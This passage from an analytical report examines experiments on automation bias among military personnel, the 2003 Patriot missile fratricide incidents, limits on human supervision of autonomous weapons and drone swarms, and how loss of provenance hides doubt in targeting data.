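Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how reliance depends on what people know about AI. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, of which the last five were harder. In each test round they gave an answer. In some rounds they had to keep it, and in the others they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change it. The survey described the adviser either as having undergone extensive testing and training or as still undergoing it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

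Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no knowledge of AI to distrust it, people with a little to overestimate it and people with a lot to rely on it appropriately. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident. The researchers scored each respondent's AI background from 0 to 1, based on quiz answers, exposure to the subject, programming experience and use of AI applications. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to a peak of 25 percent and then fell to 16 percent at the highest score.

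The curve counts every switch after AI advice, including those that corrected a mistake, so it is not a direct measure of over-reliance. There is also little evidence at its upper end. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The published coefficients give the 16 percent figure only at a score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At that score they give about 19 percent, nearly the same as for people with no background.

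Another result is better evidence of calibration because it separates good switches from bad ones. Among respondents who had scored below 60 percent in practice, Horowitz and Kahn counted the switches that corrected a mistake and those that introduced one. Corrections made up about half of these switches for respondents with little AI background and nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore have helped these low scorers choose which advice to take, even if it barely changed how often they took it.

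Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after 18 percent of AI advice, and those who had identified none switched after more than 25 percent. Respondents who generally distrusted AI paid little attention to how well tested the algorithm was. Those with above-average trust switched noticeably more often when they believed it had been tested extensively. Among well-tested advisers, people followed the human analyst most, but among poorly tested ones they preferred the algorithm.

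### Cadets and civilians of the same age

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They had invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny bonus in course points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

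Both groups identified aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. Eight of the nine conditions varied the adviser (AI or human), its description (well tested or still in testing) and its advice (right or wrong). In the ninth, respondents received no advice and could not revise their answer. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of each feature to check the advice.

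| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice, coded as aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the bottom row are about twice those in the second because the two rows count different trials. The second row (3.9 and 9.0 percent) gives shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The bottom row comes from a statistical model that covers only the trials with wrong advice. About half of all advice was wrong, so doubling the second-row figures gives 8 and 18 percent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in twelve and civilians almost one time in five. The model's 95 percent confidence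 intervals (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians) do not overlap.

The figures for aversion are less reliable. If the AI's advice was right in half of the 516 cadet trials, the 229 trials coded as aversion make up 89 percent of that half. For civilians, the share is 90 percent. These trials must include some in which people agreed with the machine. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of these trials they had probably already chosen the answer that the AI then recommended, and had no reason to switch. The paper describes a filter that keeps only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer, but the counts are too large for that filter to have been applied.

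The 44 and 45 percent figures therefore do not show how often people refused good advice. They also do not support the paper's conclusions that aversion was far more common than automation bias and that cadets were as averse as civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. A proper measure would use only trials in which the respondent first answered incorrectly and the AI was correct, but the published counts do not separate those trials from the rest.

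The result on automation bias still holds after this check and may even be understated. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who started with the right answer. Cadets probably started with the right answer more often, so they had more opportunities to be misled.

However, the cadets' greater skill might explain part of the difference. The civilians identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, even without time pressure, and guessing would give 50 percent. By the formula above, a civilian with that accuracy who believed that the AI was right 90 percent of the time should have expected it to be right in 89 percent of disagreements. For such a person, switching to the AI's answer was a sensible use of the available evidence. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures measure skill only roughly.

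Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap either. Cadets had an average AI background score of 0.41, against 0.25 for civilians, but neither this score nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice in a model that controlled for group. The groups also differed in nationality, sex (72 percent of cadets were men, against 43 percent of civilians) and how they were recruited, so the experiment cannot show whether military training caused the gap.

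The dates are another problem, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and generative AI became widely known in between. Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to accept a machine's identification of one may have changed.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it did not. For civilians, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

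Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as a sign of calibrated trust. But the description had no connection with accuracy, because chance decided whether the advice was right in both cases, so the cadets were responding to an assurance. Armed forces want staff to respond to assurances that come from honest tests in similar conditions. If the assurance comes from a sales presentation or from trials in another climate, the same habit will make staff trust a system that does not deserve it.

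The study did not test errors of omission, where people miss something because the machine gave no advice. Respondents who received no advice moved straight to the next aircraft, so they had no chance to make such an error.

### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, studies decisions closer to those of a targeting staff. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They ran two experiments in which a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel assessed proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human analysts.

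In Shereshevsky's study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than a machine, especially if they expected many civilian casualties or much damage to civilian property. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. According to the article's abstract, more detailed information about the target reduced participants' aversion to the machine source. A summary that Shereshevsky published some weeks before the article describes the gap between human and machine sources as eliminated.

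Expected harm to civilians is a good reason to demand stronger evidence from any source. This higher standard can also lead officers to treat human and machine advice more differently, even if they have no prejudice against machines. Suppose an officer considers the system slightly less reliable than a colleague. This small doubt may not matter if the target is an isolated depot, because either source would provide more than enough evidence. But the officer needs to be nearly certain if the target is beside an apartment block, and the same doubt could then change the decision. Whether this is algorithm aversion or sound judgement depends on how accurate the two sources really are.

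The comparison also leaves much of the worry about automation bias unresolved. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the project's page, asks whether decision-makers defer more to intelligence from AI than to intelligence from people. They could defer less to AI and still defer too much. For example, an officer who approved 70 percent of wrong nominations from colleagues and 60 percent of those from a machine would be more sceptical of the machine but would still approve most of its errors. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary reports how often decision-makers caught wrong recommendations.

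The effect of added detail is also hard to judge. If it makes people more willing to approve the machine's proposals, that helps only to the extent that the proposals are right. The abstract does report more thoughtful evaluation, which would be a benefit in itself. A reader commenting under the Schneier post, citing the paper's figures and tables, adds that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data and that more vengeful participants approved more strikes. If so, the threshold for a strike depends partly on who is on duty, whatever the source of the intelligence.

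### Labels on a gunner's screen

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a more immediate decision, whether to shoot. In 2024, they had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner who operates a remote weapon from 500 metres away to protect a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a person approached the team and turned out to be carrying either a weapon, which made shooting the correct decision, or a camera or phone, which made it a violation of the rules of engagement. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of a recognition aid, and others had none. The labels made no difference for the first 54 cadets, who saw clear footage. The researchers then showed darker, blurred clips to the other 27.

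Labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. The object the person carried mattered far more. In one series, cadets usually shot a person in military clothing who held an oddly shaped camera. For the clear clips, the model predicts a correct decision in only 32 percent of these cases, compared with 94 percent when the person held a rifle. For the blurred clips, the figures were 20 and 87 percent.

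The paper nevertheless concludes that cadets hesitated to shoot, because its figures for the clear clips are 96 percent correct for holding fire and 69 percent correct for shooting. But these figures appear to group the decisions by what the cadets did rather than by what they should have done. If so, nearly every decision to hold fire was right, while almost a third of the decisions to shoot were wrong. This reading fits the overall accuracy of 78 percent and implies that cadets fired in about 68 percent of the clips when only half called for it. They were too quick to shoot, and the labels did not measurably restrain them.

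A correct label would have been most useful on the camera, but the published model estimates one average label effect for each series of clips, so it could miss a benefit in those cases. The samples were also small. For an armed person in the blurred clips, the model predicts correct decisions in 70 percent of cases without a label and 87 to 90 percent with one, whether the label was right or wrong. With only 27 participants, even a difference this large could be due to chance.

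Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets may have ignored the labels because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, the action was easy to see, and they felt comfortable trusting their eyes. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, which Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues regard as a sign that trust is fragile. But half the labels in the experiment were wrong, so they carried no information about whether someone was armed, and ignoring them was calibrated reliance. The researchers suggest a reliability of 80 percent for future experiments, which would make it possible to test whether people use good advice.

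People's reports of their own reliance can also be misleading. In 45 percent of responses after an incorrect label on blurred clips, cadets described the label as a bad influence on their decision, yet incorrect labels had no detectable effect on the decisions. Cadets also remained confident when they were wrong, more so with blurred footage than with clear footage.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
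|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Aircraft, in 7 or 10 seconds | Switching peaked at moderate AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | The same aircraft | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Proposed strikes | Fewer approvals when a machine was the source |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | An approaching person, in about 20 seconds | No detectable effect of labels |

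The tasks gave people different grounds for disagreeing with the machine. Respondents in the aircraft and shooting experiments could look for themselves, and those in the aircraft task had already answered before receiving any advice. The Israeli participants had to decide whether to trust a report. An officer who reviews target nominations may be in either position. With live video, the officer can compare the label with the picture, but an officer who sees only a line in a ranked list has to decide how far to believe it.

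The stakes also differed, because the aircraft survey put no civilians at risk and so could not show the caution that grew with expected harm in the Israeli experiments. Time pressure, by contrast, may have increased reliance on the advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but difficulty combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate time pressure. In the Australian experiment, some participants found the clips too slow, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think that more urgency might have led them to rely more on the labels.

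None of the four tested whether people rely more on a machine when it can take some of the blame. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) comes closest, with three survey experiments on the American public. The experiments varied the degree of machine autonomy and measured how much respondents blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. Commanders can learn from the results how the public assigns blame, but not how an operator who expects blame will act.

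The accuracy of the advice may matter most. In both the aircraft and the Australian experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, and each participant saw only ten or twelve cases. If automation bias develops after a long series of correct answers, these experiments lacked the conditions that produce it. Their low rates of over-reliance apply to unfamiliar, unreliable systems and are weak evidence of how operators respond when a system that has been right for weeks makes an error.

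### From a survey to combat

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a targeting shift lasts for hours, and its staff may handle hundreds of recommendations, most of them right, while tired and under pressure from superiors. Decisions can also differ from those in the survey. In the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026), US forces used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to prioritize targets in real time. Staff can rely too much on such a ranking even if every target they approve is correct, for example by never looking at the cases near the bottom.

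Real consequences, which survey decisions lack, could change behaviour in either direction. In war, a launcher the officer decides not to strike may fire on the officer's own side, which could make the officer more willing to approve a strike. Knowing that real families live next door could make the same officer more careful. The Israeli experiments found that participants were sceptical of machine advice, which seems to conflict with the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's proposals. Israel disputes the investigation that reported those checks, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). Both findings could be accurate, since a person who is wary of a machine in a short experiment may stop checking it after weeks of use. The experiments cannot show how often this happens.

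The participants were also mostly at the start of their careers. Only 4 of the 81 Australian cadets reported combat experience, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers. They also point out that an organisation's procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a cause of over-reliance that no test of individuals would detect. An officer who obeys such procedures will follow wrong advice without being biased, and might have rejected the same advice in a survey.

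## Supervising weapons that act on their own

An officer who reviews target nominations makes a decision every few minutes, but a person on the loop, supervising a weapon, may have nothing to decide for weeks and then only seconds to stop the system or let it fire. A US Army general described the supervisor's job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The general wanted to know how to keep crews of the Patriot air defence system alert, because they had shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The question was passed to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and tells the story in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

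### Attention, complacency and being out of the loop

The Royal Air Force had seen the boredom part of this problem decades earlier among its radar operators. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it at the RAF's request by having people watch a pointer move round a dial for up to two hours and report whenever it skipped. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly. People who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered fully.

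In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on factories and process plants, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such experiments that nobody can watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. That claim goes further than Mackworth's figures support, since people still detect most signals after a 10 percent decline. But a weapon's supervisor may have only one signal to catch. Alarms are the usual remedy, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

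Complacency is a separate problem, in which people check a system less because it has been working. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, operators who were also doing other tasks were much worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well in both conditions. Mackworth's observers also had only one task, but their performance still declined, perhaps because a skipped step is easier to miss than a failing system. Command post crews resemble the operators with several tasks, because they also answer radios, update maps and write reports.

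People who do not control a system also lose track of its state, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. It reduces situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Someone who runs a process by hand builds this awareness while working. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over at once has minimal information and perhaps rusty skills. Something has usually gone wrong by then, and the automation may have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

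Engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, yet they then ask a person to check its decisions. The person cannot repeat the computer's work in the time available, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### Three incidents in Iraq

Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptors. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence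 an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for people to handle each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic operation, and the results impressed the Army. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the system's developers and trainers. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Operational tests showed that the software misclassified some tracks, but Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that this information was never added to training or procedures.

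In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

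The British inquiry found eight groups of contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The software's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado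 changed course.

The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft's IFF failure. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

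Commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18 flying near Karbala, and the impact killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

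Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the official investigation attributed the loss of the jet to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Standby was supposed to give people a chance to check again, but it made the decision to fire part of what sounded like a routine readiness order.

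### Would more human control have helped?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties. The panel linked three shortfalls to the attacks on friendly forces. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) worked very poorly, as training exercises had already shown. Air defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control.

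*Machine Failing* argues that better operators probably could not have done much, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the system. It traces the accidents to a development process in which developers asked for users' views only when the design was nearly finished. The Tornado shootdown partly supports both views. The Patriot crew could have avoided it by waiting, but their display showed an incoming missile, so waiting seemed to mean letting it hit them. A data link or the missing codes would have given them a reason to hold fire, but a second person looking at the same screen probably would not have.

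Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 ordinary friendly flights would have had only a 5 percent chance of producing even one mistaken shootdown. Yet because real missiles were so rare, 2 of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a classifier can be extremely accurate overall and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

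Restricting the system too much can also prevent it from defending against attack. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view this effectively removed Patriot from combat, but Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

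### The same functions in two services

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared how the two services used their systems.

| | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army, around 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | By hand, or with separate automatic rules for IFF queries, identification and removing clutter | By hand or automatic |
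| Crew must approve firing | "Auto SM" | "Semiautomatic" |
| Fires unless the crew stops it | "Auto-Special" | "Automatic" |
| Preferred practice | Decisions by people | Automatic mode as the default |
| Crew | Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track | Often inexperienced people in key positions |
| Message of training | Equipment may be faulty, and training never ends | React quickly, engage early, trust the system |

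The Navy's approach fits the research on monitoring better. Sailors who identify tracks themselves keep some of the awareness that a passive observer loses, and a crew can automate one function without handing over the rest. But the two services' records are not enough to determine which approach is safer, because the services have fought in different conditions and had too few serious accidents to compare. The Navy has also had a serious accident, when the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, rejected correct output before shooting down an airliner.

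The Navy's scepticism about its equipment also had limits. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF might malfunction and told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, they had to assume it was an enemy. A ship might therefore also have shot down a Tornado whose transponder had failed.

Requiring approval also does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. The British account of the Tornado incident is consistent with this.

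The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so crews no longer have to use standby for this purpose. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the setting as a step back from full automation. It did not remove the underlying difficulty, as Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

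### From written rules to learned models

In 2003, Patriot was rule-based automation that recognised missiles using criteria that engineers had written. The evidence about people still applies fairly directly to learned models, because a supervisor's attention and awareness do not depend on how the software reaches its answer. A learned model might distinguish a Tornado from a missile far better than the old criteria did, but because threats are rare, even a small error rate would still matter among 41,000 friendly sorties. According to Hawley's 2007 report, Patriot's developers were looking to artificial intelligence to fix the misclassifications, but the problem of whether crew and machine together were reliable enough remained.

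Errors are harder to diagnose and repair in a learned model than in a rule-based system. British investigators could compare the Tornado's flight path with the system's criteria, see that it met them and recommend tighter ones. A learned model has no explicit criteria to check, so engineers have to infer from tests why it classified an aircraft as a missile, and retraining it to fix one mistake may change its behaviour elsewhere. Crews can memorise a known weakness of a rule, such as its treatment of steep descents, but they may not know which conditions should make them suspicious of a learned model. The model can also assign a label with high confidence to something unlike anything in its training data.

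### A time budget

Suppose a missile travels at 1 km per second and the radar detects it 40 km away. It will arrive in 40 seconds, but the crew does not have 40 seconds to think. If D is the detection distance, R the distance at which the interceptor must meet the threat, v the threat's speed and u the interceptor's average speed, the time left for judgement is

(D − R)/v − R/u − classification time − launch time

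In this invented example, the interception must happen at least 10 km away, the interceptor averages 1 km per second, classification takes 8 seconds, and passing the order and launching take 4. Together with the interceptor's 10-second flight, these steps take 22 seconds. The missile reaches the 10 km point after 30 seconds, which leaves a margin of 8. The example illustrates how quickly that margin changes.

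| Threat | Time to reach 10 km | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km per second, detected at 40 km | 30 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 km per second, detected at 30 km | 20 seconds | None (2 seconds short) |
| 0.25 km per second, detected at 40 km | 120 seconds | 98 seconds |
| 0.25 km per second, detected at 20 km | 40 seconds | 18 seconds |

If four fast missiles arrive together and one person judges them in turn, that person has 2 of the 8 seconds for each. The crew also has no time to fire one interceptor, check the result and fire another. To have 3 seconds for that check, they would have had to launch the first interceptor 6 seconds before the radar detected the threat.

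In eight seconds, an operator may be able to act on something they already know, such as that a friendly aircraft is due on that route, but they do not have time to call another unit and ask. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had several times as long and still could not find out what the aircraft was.

Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Air defenders have less choice, because the enemy determines how quickly they must respond. Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that defending against a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who supervise too closely can prevent the system from working. People therefore have to make most of the useful judgements about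 a fast missile before the radar detects it.

### How many systems one person can supervise

A supervisor of several drones has a time budget too. Suppose a drone can work alone for a period A and then needs a person's attention for a period B. One person can serve at most

(A + B)/B

drones. If each flies alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the limit is ten. If the supervisor also needs half a minute to work out what that drone has been doing, the limit falls to seven.

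Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that only one drone needs help at a time. If each of five drones needs help a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, then when one needs help there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the other four does too. With ten drones, the chance is 61 percent. In war, these problems will often not be independent, since jamming or a change in the weather can affect every drone at once. A supervisor who copes easily on an ordinary day may then have to deal with ten problems at the same time.

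One person can supervise more drones when the autopilots are better, the tasks are similar and the displays quickly explain each drone's situation. Unreliable links, unfamiliar ground and decisions with serious consequences reduce the number. In an experiment Bainbridge cites, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. If the drones hardly ever need help, the formula gives a very high limit, but the supervisor then has to watch for rare events, as Mackworth's observers did.

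When the drones in a swarm coordinate among themselves, one person can send the whole group to search a valley, and adding drones need not add much work to directing them. The work of judging targets, however, grows with the number of possible targets the drones find. If 100 drones each find one possible target every ten minutes, a supervisor who must approve every attack has an average of six seconds for each. The same person might be able to direct the flight of 100 drones but properly judge the targets found by only three or four.

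A claim that one operator controls a certain number of drones means little without the number of decisions the operator made, the time each took and how many were right. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI, Schraagen quotes a warning that engineers can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough. He also points out that a ratio of operators to aircraft counts only the people who fly the drones, while hundreds of others may work on choosing the targets, sometimes for months.

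### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A supervisor has the same information and the same seconds to act whether the system requires approval for each engagement or allows a veto. The two arrangements differ in what happens if the supervisor does nothing. For example, a supervisor facing the nine real missiles and two misclassified tracks of 2003 might always judge correctly but fail to respond in time in 30 percent of cases. If the system required approval, about three real missiles would go unanswered and no friendly aircraft would come under fire. If it allowed a veto, it would engage all nine missiles but have about a 50 percent chance of firing on at least one friendly aircraft. The better choice depends on what the missiles could hit, how many friendly aircraft are nearby and how often the supervisor will respond in time, but approval makes sense where a delay would do little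 harm.

Setting limits in advance lets people make decisions while they still have time to think and consult. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships at close range, have worked this way since long before modern AI. According to Schraagen, operators activate them and set limits on the speed and angle of approach of the objects they may fire at. The guns will also destroy a friendly object that fits those limits. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy extend the idea by searching an area for a class of target, for example enemy radars. US policy classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if someone can override it. Schraagen calls such autonomy "bounded" and argues that the bounds make human control possible.

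A limit on target type depends on the system classifying targets correctly, while limits on area and time still work when the classification is wrong. Patriot was allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles and ballistic missiles. It fired at a Tornado because it had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and at an F/A-18 because it had followed a false ballistic missile track. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which would have protected the Tornado however the software classified it, provided the crews and the system followed them.

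Limiting how long automatic firing was switched on could have reduced the danger further. The main fighting lasted about 30 days and involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles. If commanders had been able to switch on automatic firing for only ten minutes around each engagement, it would have been active for 90 minutes, or 0.2 percent of the period. Assuming flights were spread evenly, friendly aircraft would have had 0.2 percent of the exposure they would have had under continuous automatic firing. This would have required early and reliable warning of every launch, and it would not have helped against anti-radiation missiles, which may arrive without such warning.

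Limits set in advance can stop being appropriate when the situation changes. A road that was empty when a loitering munition took off may be full of refugees an hour later. Shorter missions and smaller areas reduce this risk but make the weapon less useful. If the target criteria are narrow, a defensive weapon may fail to engage a missile that the planners did not expect.

Adaptive allocation moves tasks between people and software as conditions change, and is meant to keep the supervisor from becoming bored or overloaded. The software might take over routine tracking during an attack and return it in quiet periods, so that the crew stays familiar with the tactical picture. Bainbridge similarly suggested that factory operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. To reallocate tasks automatically, the system needs some measure of how the supervisor is coping. In *Miscalibration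 of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) propose monitoring operators' performance as well as the machine's, much as some cars monitor drivers by video.

Handing over control of a weapon is dangerous because the crew can lose track of who has it. *Machine Failing* describes how the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain switched its navigation system to a backup mode in 2017, which allowed crew at different stations to take over the steering. They became confused about which station controlled which propeller, and the ship hit a tanker, killing ten sailors. A weapon crew that is unsure who has control faces the same problem with less time to resolve it. If a handover takes ten seconds and the crew has only eight to judge a missile, the handover has to happen between attacks.

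## Whether the person deciding can trace the evidence

An officer who approves a strike on a building usually has more time than a Patriot crew, but the extra time helps little if the officer cannot find out why the building is on the target list. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and what was done to it. Without it, the officer can judge whether a proposed strike makes sense but cannot check whether evidence supports it.

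### How doubt gets lost

Suppose an analyst in 2014 looks at one satellite picture, taken at a poor angle, and concludes that a low building in a naval compound is probably a storehouse. Twelve years later, an officer sees a map symbol labelled "naval storehouse" and has to decide whether to strike the building. The analyst's doubt could have disappeared at any of several steps in between.

The first is the database entry. The database has a field for the type of building but may have none for the analyst's confidence, so the analyst enters "probably a storehouse" as "storehouse". The date on the record may be the date of the last edit. If a clerk corrects the spelling of the town in 2025, the record will look a year old although nobody has examined the building since 2014.

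Fusion software then combines the record with other information. Maven, for example, generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as military databases, according to Defense One (2026). Agreement between sources is good evidence if they are independent. But a map layer and an old target list may both have copied the building's type from the same database, and the officer then sees three matching entries that all go back to one picture. The difference this makes can be very large:

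odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Suppose the odds that a building is military are 1 to 4 before any entries are considered, and each entry is 10 times likelier if the building is military than if it is civilian. Three independent entries raise the probability that the building is military from 20 percent to 99.6 percent. If two of the entries are copies of the third, they add no evidence, and the probability rises to only 71 percent.

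Ranking hides doubt in another way, because software that sorts targets by military value may put a possible headquarters above a confirmed fuel dump. A hurried reader may take the high rank as a sign of confidence in the identification. If a language model then summarises the target folder, it may keep the label "naval storehouse" and leave out the evidence for it, "one picture, 2014", because the label looks like the main point. Once someone puts the summary into the standard format of an intelligence report, readers may assume that an analyst has checked it, because they know the format from documents that analysts have checked.

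Even if all of these steps worked as intended, the officer would still have no way of knowing that the case depends on a guess made twelve years earlier.

A record that was correct when entered can become wrong as it ages. If a share c of sites changes use each year, the probability that a correct record is still correct after t years is (1 − c)^t. Of 1,000 records that were correct ten years ago, about 96 would now be wrong if 1 percent of sites changed use each year, and about 10 if 0.1 percent did. Nobody has published the real rate for military sites, and it must vary a lot, since runways seldom change use while a building at the edge of a base easily can.

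### The school in Minab

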